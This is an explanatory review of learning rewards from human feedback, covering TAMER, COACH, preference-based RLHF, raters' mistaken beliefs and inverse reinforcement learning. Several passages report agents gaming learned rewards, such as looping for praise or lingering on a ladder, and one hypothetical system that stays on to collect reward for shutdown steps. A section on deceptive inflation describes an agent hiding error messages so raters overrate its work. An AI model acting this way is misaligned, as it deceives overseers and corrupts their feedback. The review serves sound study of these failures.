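An algorithm from 2009 already treated feedback in roughly this way. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. (Knox later led the review of driving rewards.) TAMER learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action, written Ĥ(s, a). When the person gives feedback h, the algorithm moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

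Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far each piece of feedback moves the prediction. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the person gives no feedback, the prediction stays the same, because the person may have looked away or may already be satisfied with the agent.

This is the same as learning from reward with γ = 0, so the agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough, because an attentive trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account before responding. The agent has no reason to go around a loop to collect praise, because it doesn't add up feedback across actions.

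Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, more than any earlier method that updated after each move. In the mountain car task, agents trained by 19 people learned faster on average than a standard algorithm that received −1 per step. The people with no background in computer science did at least as well as those with one.

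Knox and Stone later tested what happens when an agent looks further ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they used the models of feedback that TAMER had learned from the 19 mountain car trainers as reward functions for another algorithm. Without discounting, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the time limit. The cars that Knox and Stone watched went round in circuits and collected more predicted praise than cars that did the task well.

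Those trainers had been responding to an agent that didn't look ahead, so they might have given different feedback to one that did. In a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent in a maze, with a discount rate between 0 and 1 that applied from the start. The higher the rate, the less often agents reached the goal. Feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop with a net gain in reward. Some trainers seem to have adapted by giving less praise. One trainer, whose agent had a rate of 0.9, reported that it responded only to the punishment key.

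### COACH: judge an action against current behaviour

TAMER relies on trainers giving the same feedback for a given action in a given place throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people don't do this. They told trainers that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking round forbidden tiles to a goal. In all three cases, the dog behaved as described for two runs, then took the same safe but roundabout route on the third.

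People scored the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, since the step was then an improvement, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good, since the step was then a disappointment.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, both under the agent's current behavior. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If the dog almost always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the dog almost always takes the best route, the middle one's advantage is about −1. The best route's advantage is then close to 0, which would explain why trainers praise a well-trained dog less.

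Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and scolding moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability stops an action from becoming more likely merely because the agent takes it often. Many learning programs have a critic, which estimates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the person replaces the critic, as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains.

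When praise becomes weaker, COACH still makes the praised action more likely, but TAMER can make it less likely. Suppose a TAMER agent predicts feedback of 3 for staying still and 2.5 for moving forward. It stays still, and the trainer gives it a 1. With α = 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2, so the praise for staying causes the agent to move forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real wheeled robot.

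They also trained the robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned each behaviour in under two minutes with COACH, but with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones, not the two that the trainer built up from parts. One of the researchers did all the training, using techniques that COACH was designed to support, so the results show that COACH can work on a robot but not how well it would work for other trainers.

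*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to agents that learn from raw screen images in Minecraft. MacGlashan and colleagues had shown that their basic rule settles on a locally best policy if feedback equals the advantage. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can end up with a poor policy under each of three types of feedback: advantage, ordinary reward, and a judgement based on the policy the person wants. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three.

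### The trainer's idea of the correct action

TAMER and COACH avoid the loops by relying on the trainer's foresight, which may be wrong. Suppose a trainer believes the mountain car should always drive towards the goal, and scolds it for backing away. A TAMER agent will learn to drive forward and stall on the slope, however long the training lasts. COACH has the same weakness, because the trainer will misjudge the advantage of backing up. An agent that maximizes a reward for reaching the top could eventually learn that backing up helps. The same trade-off arises when a language model learns from an overseer's forecast of which steps will work.

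Knox and Stone expected a TAMER agent's performance to be limited by what its teacher could tell it. The Tetris results suggest that this limit can be low. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Programs that searched for good policies using the game's own score needed thousands of games, but they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

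They later partly solved the problem in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) by making the task continuous, so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept collecting feedback. In the dog's case, going home would then earn 2.5 points every four steps, or about 0.63 per step, compared with 0.17 for the six-step loop. Even pacing up and down for a trainer who praises every step on the path would earn only 0.5 per step.

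With this change, agents in the maze learned well from human feedback while looking far ahead. Knox and Stone report this as the first success of its kind. Further tests suggested that these agents learned where the goal was as well as which steps to take. An agent that knows the goal can find another route if somebody blocks the usual one, and might find a better route than the trainer knows.

The success depended on the maze having only 30 squares, few enough for the agent to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. When the agent mostly updated the values of nearby squares, as many practical algorithms do, the trainers' tendency to praise caused problems again. Looking ahead also doesn't remove the trainer's opinions from the reward. If most of the praise is for following a particular route, the agent still has a reason to prefer that route to a better one.

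## Rewards learned from people's choices between clips of behaviour

The people who trained the virtual dog had to watch every move it made, which is impractical for an agent that may need thousands of hours of play to learn a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained a neural network to predict their choices. The network then supplied the reward. Developers later used the same approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT and other language models.

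Learning a reward from people's choices between clips means nobody has to write a reward function, but it requires an assumption about why a person prefers one clip to another. The usual assumption leaves out what people expect to happen after a clip ends. If those expectations influence their choices, the learned reward can reflect them.

### The standard method

Three processes run side by side. The agent acts and learns from the current version of the reward. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or says they can't tell. The reward network learns from all the choices made so far, using this formula:

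P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards that the network assigns to the steps in each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers clip 1. If they are equal, it gives 50%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Elo ratings work on the same principle, with players in place of clips.

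On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method also worked for a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would be hard to describe in a hand-written reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The formula counts only the reward inside the clip, and Christiano and colleagues instructed their raters to judge the same way: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

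### Raters' ideas about good play

Raters' opinions about how to succeed influenced the learned rewards, and sometimes they helped. Raters comparing clips of a four-legged robot learning to run were told to prefer those in which it stood upright. The robot learned to run better from their choices than from simulated choices calculated from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes anyone. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score.

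Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of an expert player to the method and tested it on nine games. Most of their experiments used simulated raters, which always chose the clip that earned more points. When they used people instead, results were better in one game, similar in most, and clearly worse in three.

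In two of those three, Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit when play restarted. The raters may have got this priority from the researchers, since the 2017 guide to Breakout lists hitting the ball before breaking the blocks. In the third, Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive.

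Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to help in games with rare rewards, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour. The evidence is weak, because they had only one run per game with the full set of human choices, and raters' careless mistakes explain part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge. Still, one would expect such pits if raters reward a step for where they think it leads.

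### The agent that stayed on the ladder

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes how the player's character has to climb down two ladders, cross the screen, jump over a monster and climb another ladder to reach it.

Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful training runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the reward predicted by the network rose while the game score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues report that in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward function gave it reward for being near the key, which it could take only once but stand beside indefinitely. In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent walked back and forth under a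 window where a suspect was hiding.

Marklund and colleagues treat the ladder as a case of confusing reward with value. This describes the learned reward well, but people's expectations probably didn't cause the confusion. Ibarz and colleagues froze the network from the best of several runs, and only the simulated raters had several runs, so the network was probably trained on simulated choices. Those choices depended only on the points earned within each clip, not on what might follow.

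Imprecise timing in the learned reward is a more likely cause. If a clip in which the agent climbs the last rungs and grabs the key is chosen over one in which nothing happens, the choice doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the network may reward the climb as well as the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and that agents could exploit the imprecise timing. Christiano and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this, also with simulated choices. Their network rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, and they suspected that this was why some agents learned slightly better from the network's reward than from the true one.

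Continued feedback largely solved the problem in these games. Once an agent starts to linger on the ladder, raters see clips of it lingering and can mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen networks. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. Continued feedback helps only if raters see the behaviour as a fault. A rater who mistakes standing next to the key for progress will keep rewarding it.

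### A small error that ruins the policy

Marklund and colleagues constructed a task with three states in which a small confusion of means with ends does the most harm possible. One might expect it to do little harm, because an agent that earns a little for the means could still earn more by reaching the end.

The agent begins in a start state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the end, where the reward is a large number M. From the end it always goes back to the start.

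Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps at the start, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, and no policy does worse. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except at the means, where it is 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
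|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 19 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.19 | 21 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |

Any reward above about 0.2 at the means makes the best policy under the proxy the worst one under the true reward.

A designer could easily make an error of this size. An agent at the means has already finished its long wait, so the value there is about 18.6 points higher than at the start, nearly as high as the end's 19.8. A proxy that blends 90% true reward with 10% value gives a reward of roughly 1 at the means. Just over 6% value is enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value, the agent stays at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

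They name two features that make a task this fragile:

- There are states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often.
- There are states with a high value that it can visit often, although their reward is well below average.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the key is the first kind of state and the top rung is the second. The proof covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for later work.

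They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If the therapist gets reward for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The company would surely notice and fix this, but the next intermediate goal might need its own fix. In another of their examples, people want a system to shut down, and it gets reward for steps toward shutting down. The system could then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

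### How choices can turn value into reward

A learned reward can include value because of blurred timing, or because raters count value when they judge clips. Suppose people score a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Marklund and colleagues work out what the standard method learns from such people when the clips being compared are single steps from the same starting state.

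The two clips start in the same state, so the reward for that state cancels. The choice then depends on which clip reaches the state with the higher value. The standard formula has no term for value, so a learned reward that depends only on the state can match the choices only if the difference in reward between the two states reached equals the difference in their values. Ibarz and colleagues learned a reward of this kind in their Atari experiments, where the network saw the screen but not the action.

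The learned reward is therefore the value function plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons that link all the states. In the three-state task with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on this reward stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value, but a small share of value can be enough to keep the agent at the means.

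### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People may not choose as this theorem assumes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues agree that people consider more than the reward in the clip, but propose that they judge how good the agent's decisions are.

In one example, the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. The agent loses 2 points in both, so the standard formula predicts that people will choose at random. In another example, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, so the formula predicts that people will tend to choose the first clip.

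Knox and colleagues instead score a clip by its cumulative advantage, the sum of its actions' advantages. They measure each action's advantage against the best policy, whereas COACH measures it against the agent's current behaviour. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. A step away from the goal loses one point and adds another step to the journey, which loses a second, so its advantage is −2. The clip that moves away scores −4 and the clip that moves closer scores 0.

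Knox and colleagues collected choices from people in a grid task and found that this model predicted those choices better than the standard formula and produced policies that better matched people's interests. That is good evidence that people consider what a clip leads to. The model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less true where people have less expertise.

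Their follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), shows that if people choose by advantage, the standard method learns an estimate of the advantage and uses it as a reward. An exact estimate does no harm, because it gives the agent the same rewards as shaping with the ideal potential, V*.

In the three-state task, staying at the means has an advantage of about −1.19, so an agent rewarded by advantage moves on. An agent rewarded by value stays, because it receives more reward on each step at the means than at the start. Whether the standard method causes harm therefore depends on what people judge when they compare clips and on whether the learned reward can depend on the agent's action.

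Errors in the estimates can cause the same problem again. If the estimate for the best action is slightly above 0 in a few neighbouring states, the agent may find a cycle whose estimates add up to more than 0 and repeat it forever. Knox and colleagues recommend that the agent take the action with the highest estimated advantage instead of adding up the estimates, much as TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted praise.

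They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this. Training usually pushes a language model to maximise the score of its current reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. That looks short-sighted if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

### A person who thinks the grid wraps around

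A rater's forecast is useful only if it is right. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person thinks a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, but a wall blocks the way.

Suppose the grid is a single row of ten squares with the treasure on square 10. Each step costs 1 point, and the robot is on square 2. In clip A it takes one step left, to square 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to square 4. There are three ways to score the clips:

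- partial return = the sum of the rewards in the clip
- cumulative advantage = the sum of the advantages in the clip
- bootstrapped return = the sum of the rewards in the clip + V(last state)

The standard formula uses the partial return. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, which adds V, the future reward that the person expects from the state where the clip ends, even if that expectation is wrong. The prize for the treasure adds the same amount to both clips, so the table leaves it out.

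| Score | Person's belief | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Either | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage | There is a wall | −2 | 0 | B |
| Cumulative advantage | The row wraps around | 0 | −4 | A |
| Bootstrapped return | There is a wall | −10 | −8 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | The row wraps around | −2 | −6 | A |

A person who believes the row wraps around thinks the treasure is one step from square 1, so for them clip A scores −1 for the step taken and −1 for the step to come. If people judged clips by partial return, even a person who knows about the wall would prefer clip A because it is shorter, which makes little sense.

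Now suppose the mistaken person chooses clip A, and the learning algorithm has a correct map. If it uses the cumulative advantage model, it treats the choice as if the person also knew about the wall. On a correct map, going left is a good decision only if there is something good on the left, so the algorithm infers a large reward there, when the person actually chose the clip because of a false belief about the layout. The robot then goes to the wall and stays.

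The standard method can make a similar mistake because it can attribute the appeal of the left end only to reward. The reward it learns depends on which pairs of clips it is trained on. Marklund and Van Roy show that a skewed selection can make it rank two actions in the wrong order even if the person's beliefs are correct. This happens if the worse action usually appears in clips that end somewhere promising.

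An algorithm that uses the bootstrapped return estimates two functions, r for reward and V for value, so it can attribute the appeal of square 1 to V without changing r. Comparisons between clips that end on the same square help separate r from V. Suppose one clip goes straight from square 2 to square 1, and another goes to square 3 first and then back to square 1. V(square 1) counts equally in both, so the person prefers the shorter clip whatever they think lies to the left. After training, the robot discards V, keeps r, and uses its own correct map to plan a route to the right.

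### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that, for some reward function, the person prefers whole futures with more total reward. Whole futures here are endless runs of behaviour and gambles between them.

The second assumption is that the person imagines how things will continue after each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. What they imagine may be completely wrong, but they must imagine the agent and the world working in the same way after every clip, and they must think that where a run begins stops mattering in the long run. This excludes a person who thinks that one early step can permanently determine what happens to the agent.

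Given these assumptions, the alignment theorem has two parts. First, there is a pair of functions, r and V, whose bootstrapped return accounts for all the person's choices between clips. Second, in any such pair, r ranks whole futures as the person does. The second part is the useful one, because an algorithm can use any pair that fits all the choices without knowing what the person believes.

Mistaken beliefs can change the reward in such a pair only by a constant. In the proof, Marklund and Van Roy subtract the long-run average the person expects from every reward. A person with false beliefs expects the wrong average, but subtracting the same number at every step doesn't change which futures are better.

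### Simulated people with real disagreements

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One knew the grid had walls, and the other believed it wrapped around and so placed a high value on all the corners. Both people chose between random clips of three positions each.

The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Marklund and Van Roy had made the test harder by leaving out clips that ended on the same square. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, 15,000 comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours for a grid of 25 squares.

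Learning became much slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the values then outweighed the rewards. Making all clips end on the same square removed most of this problem. Anyone collecting comparisons could do the same, though in a complicated environment it may be hard to find clips that end in the same state.

The simulated people chose between clips by bootstrapped return, which was also the model that the algorithm was fitting. Marklund and Van Roy also analysed what happens when people choose in some other way. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals, given unlimited comparisons and an algorithm that knows how the environment works.

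| How people choose | Algorithm uses partial return | Algorithm uses cumulative advantage | Algorithm uses bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other models in every row. Partial return is the special case in which V is 0 everywhere. But like the others, bootstrapped return fails if people judge decisions by mistaken beliefs. Suppose a clip shows the robot on square 1 pushing left against the wall and going nowhere. A person who judges by outcomes sees a wasted step, but one who judges decisions and still believes that the row wraps around thinks the robot made the right move. No amount of comparison with other clips will then reveal that the belief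 is false, and the robot learns to push against the wall.

### Do people choose this way?

The study by Knox and colleagues is the main evidence from real people, and it supports models that account for what comes after a clip. But they trained their participants on the task before asking them to choose, so the study provides little evidence about people who misunderstand the task. The 2026 work on preferences and beliefs discussed below is limited to theory and simulators, and the bootstrapped return still seems untested on people with known false beliefs.

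People probably don't follow any single model. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the phrasing of a question can influence which they judge. Ibarz and colleagues asked their raters to ignore the future, but this didn't fully work, as the raters still rewarded promising exploration.

Marklund and Van Roy list other simplifications. They model the rater as having one fixed belief about how the world works, but a real rater might be unsure or might learn from the clips. A rater who sees the robot bump into the wall a few times will presumably stop believing that the grid wraps around. Their theory also requires that the reward depend only on states and actions in the clip.

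*RENEW* (2026) shows how much it matters which question people are asked. It deals with agents that practise inside a learned simulator, which may wrongly let a robot pass through walls. A person asked which of two simulated clips is better for the task may pick the one where the robot passes through a wall, because it reaches the goal sooner, but will reject that clip if asked which is more realistic. *RENEW* uses answers to the second question to correct the simulator. This collects people's beliefs about the world separately from their goals, and it works as long as those beliefs are accurate, as they usually are about solid walls.

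### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that runs commands on a user's computer while the rater sees only a log of the output. The rater has to guess from the log how well the agent did.

Suppose a success is worth 1 to the rater and a failure 0. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may come from either. If the rater believes that 90% of empty logs come from successes, they value an empty log at 0.9. Hiding the error message then raises a failed run's score from 0 to 0.9, so training favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the rater systematically overestimates the agent's performance.

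A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the rater, who finds detailed logs annoying enough to take off 0.2 and believes that only half of empty logs come from successes. A success with a detailed log then looks worth 0.8, and a success with an empty log looks worth 0.5. Training therefore favours detailed logs, although the rater would have been happier with a success and an empty log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent does worse by the rater's own standards in order to show that it did well.

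An algorithm with a model of the rater's beliefs could correct for some of this. If the model included the rater's 90% confidence that an empty log means success, the algorithm could treat the 0.9 as a weighted average of the values of a success and a hidden failure, instead of as the value of an empty log. That average alone doesn't determine the two values, since 1 and 0 would produce it, and so would 0.9 and 0.9. The algorithm would need other comparisons, such as ones in which the rater can see the failure.

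The algorithm would also need to account for the rater's false beliefs. Gong and Zhang showed in 2020 that an algorithm can otherwise infer the wrong reward from people's ratings of clips. Marklund and Van Roy, who note this result, suggest combining the bootstrapped return with Lang and colleagues' approach, so that one model covers the rater's mistakes about the future and about events they didn't see.

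The algorithm may also observe only part of what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses an algorithm that must estimate the hidden state of the world from its observations. Errors in those estimates carry over into the learned reward, adding to the usual error from having too few comparisons.

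## Demonstrations by people who are wrong about the world

A person can show an agent what to do instead of judging its behaviour. The agent can then copy the demonstrator's actions, as AlphaGo's first network did when DeepMind trained it to predict experts' moves. Alternatively, the agent can look for the reward function that best explains the actions, then work out for itself how to collect that reward. Researchers call this second approach inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward to behaviour.

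*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the usual reasons for inferring a reward function. The agent may have to outperform people, work in settings where nobody has demonstrated the task, or be understandable to its users. A reward function is also usually a much shorter description of a task than an account of what to do in every situation.

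If a demonstrator acts on a false belief, a program that copies the demonstrations will repeat the mistake. A program that learns a reward from them may infer that the demonstrator wanted the result of the mistake, and then pursue that result in situations the demonstrator never faced.

### A driver who avoids an open bridge

Suppose a driver can cross a town in 10 minutes by a bridge or in 25 by a ring road. If the bridge is closed, the driver has to turn back and the whole trip takes 40 minutes. The bridge is open, but the driver has heard about repairs and thinks it is 80% likely to be closed. The expected time by the bridge is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 minutes, so the driver takes the ring road.

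A program that copies the driver also takes the ring road and wastes 15 minutes. Another program might infer the driver's reward, using the information that the bridge is open and assuming the driver has it too. It will infer that the driver dislikes the bridge enough to lose 15 minutes avoiding it. If it treats this as a dislike of bridges in general, it will take detours on other trips where the driver would gladly cross a bridge.

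Most inverse reinforcement learning programs allow for mistakes, but only random ones. They assume that people take better actions more often, usually with this formula:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Suppose β is 0.2 per minute. A driver who doesn't mind the bridge and knows it is open would then take the ring road on about 5% of trips. One such trip could be a slip, but the probability of five in a row is only about 1 in 4 million. With a dislike worth 15 minutes, that probability rises to about 3%, and with a dislike worth 30 minutes, to 78%. Each additional ring-road trip therefore raises the probability the program assigns to a strong dislike that doesn't exist. The driver may also go on believing the bridge is closed, because taking the ring road never reveals that it is open.

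Let p be the driver's estimate of the chance of closure and d the driver's dislike of the bridge in minutes. The driver prefers the ring road whenever

10 + 30p + d > 25, or 30p + d > 15

An 80% chance of closure with no dislike satisfies this, and so does a dislike equivalent to 20 minutes with no fear of closure, or a 30% chance with a dislike equivalent to 10 minutes. To distinguish the belief from the dislike, the observer needs a trip on which one of the two is known. If the driver passes a sign showing that the bridge is open and still takes the ring road, the driver dislikes the bridge. If the driver is rushing to catch a train and cares only about time, the detour must come from the belief that the bridge may be closed.

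### Changing a belief changes the feedback

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether false beliefs affect what people teach. In a randomised trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped plan a cartoon elf's routes to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and the rest read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move, so participants couldn't revise their beliefs by watching it.

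The participants then chose between routes, corrected routes, and interrupted routes by placing obstacles. Those who had read about slippery ground favoured routes farther from the holes. The researchers traced an average of 0.46 standard deviations of this shift (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65) to measured beliefs about slipping. They found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching between them probably wouldn't remove the problem.

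A program designed on the assumption that everyone knew the true state of the ground could wrongly infer from this caution that people like long routes. But Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a program on the feedback, so the trial doesn't establish how wrong the learned reward would be. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs didn't explain, perhaps because some people took them as a hint about which routes to pick. Most real misunderstandings are subtler than the stark difference between the two descriptions of the ground.

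### Finding the beliefs first

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed learning what people believe from tasks whose goal is known, like the rush to the train. They assume that a person acts nearly optimally for the world the person imagines. The value of an action to that person is

Q(s, a) = the average of R + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that the person expects

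An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program uses the true probability of each next state and searches for the reward R. On tasks where R is known, Reddy and colleagues instead use the true R and search for the expectations about the next state that make the person's actions most probable. They can then use those expectations to infer the reward on a new task.

The method needs several known tasks with targets in different places, so that the same expectations have to fit the person's behaviour in all of them. With only one task, any behaviour could come from a person who expects every action to lead straight to the target.

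In one simulation, a user on a 7 × 7 grid had the controls mixed up, for instance thinking that the down button moved left. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover this user's reward, but succeeded once Reddy and colleagues supplied the beliefs their method had learned. Another method, which estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

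In a study with people, 12 participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags in the game Lunar Lander. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. Participants crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game.

Reddy and colleagues used this to help people play. The system calculated where a player's command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the command that would take it there in the real one. Each participant played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed less, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

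This is good evidence that the estimates were useful, but it doesn't establish that the players held those beliefs. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model because the real one is too hard to use. They tested reward inference only on simulated users, who gave 1,000 demonstrations for each known task, whereas the players gave five.

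### Estimating beliefs and goals together

Often nobody has a set of tasks with known goals, so Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate the reward and the person's beliefs together. Their program learns from ratings of a robot's behaviour, but the difficulty is the same as with demonstrations. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner sensibly avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood, and an owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating.

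Gong and Zhang's program assumes that people imagine the best behaviour for their own goals and beliefs, and rate the robot higher the more closely it matches that behaviour. The program then searches for a reward and a set of beliefs that together explain the ratings. In a simulation, a person thought the robot's up and down commands were reversed. Programs that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned nearly the opposite of the person's reward. Gong and Zhang's program recovered the right pattern, with about half the error of the other programs.

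They also tested people's ratings of a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can use an umbrella, which keeps it dry but may make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels. They recruited 20 people online for each group, and 12 in each gave usable answers.

Before rating anything, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. They thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot), although Gong and Zhang had made the humanoid less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The program correctly inferred both differences from the ratings. A version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. The study had 12 people per group and only two comparisons,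 so it is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works on real people.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

These methods all rely on assumptions about how people plan, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, with its biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π looks for a pair that satisfies

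p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner satisfies this, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. In the driver's case, all of these explanations predict exactly the same trips:

- The driver wants a quick trip and wrongly thinks the bridge is probably closed.
- The driver plans perfectly and enjoys taking precisely the roads that the driver takes.
- The driver wants nothing and takes the ring road mechanically.
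- The driver wants to arrive as late as possible, has the same false belief, and always picks the route that looks worst for that goal.

Watching the driver in more towns doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the driver would do everywhere. A robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the driver's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

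Most people would reject the last three explanations as contrived, but preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it, so no pair's program can be much shorter than the policy's. A contrived pair's program is barely longer than the policy's, because it adds only a few lines, such as "give 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other" and "take the action with the highest immediate reward".

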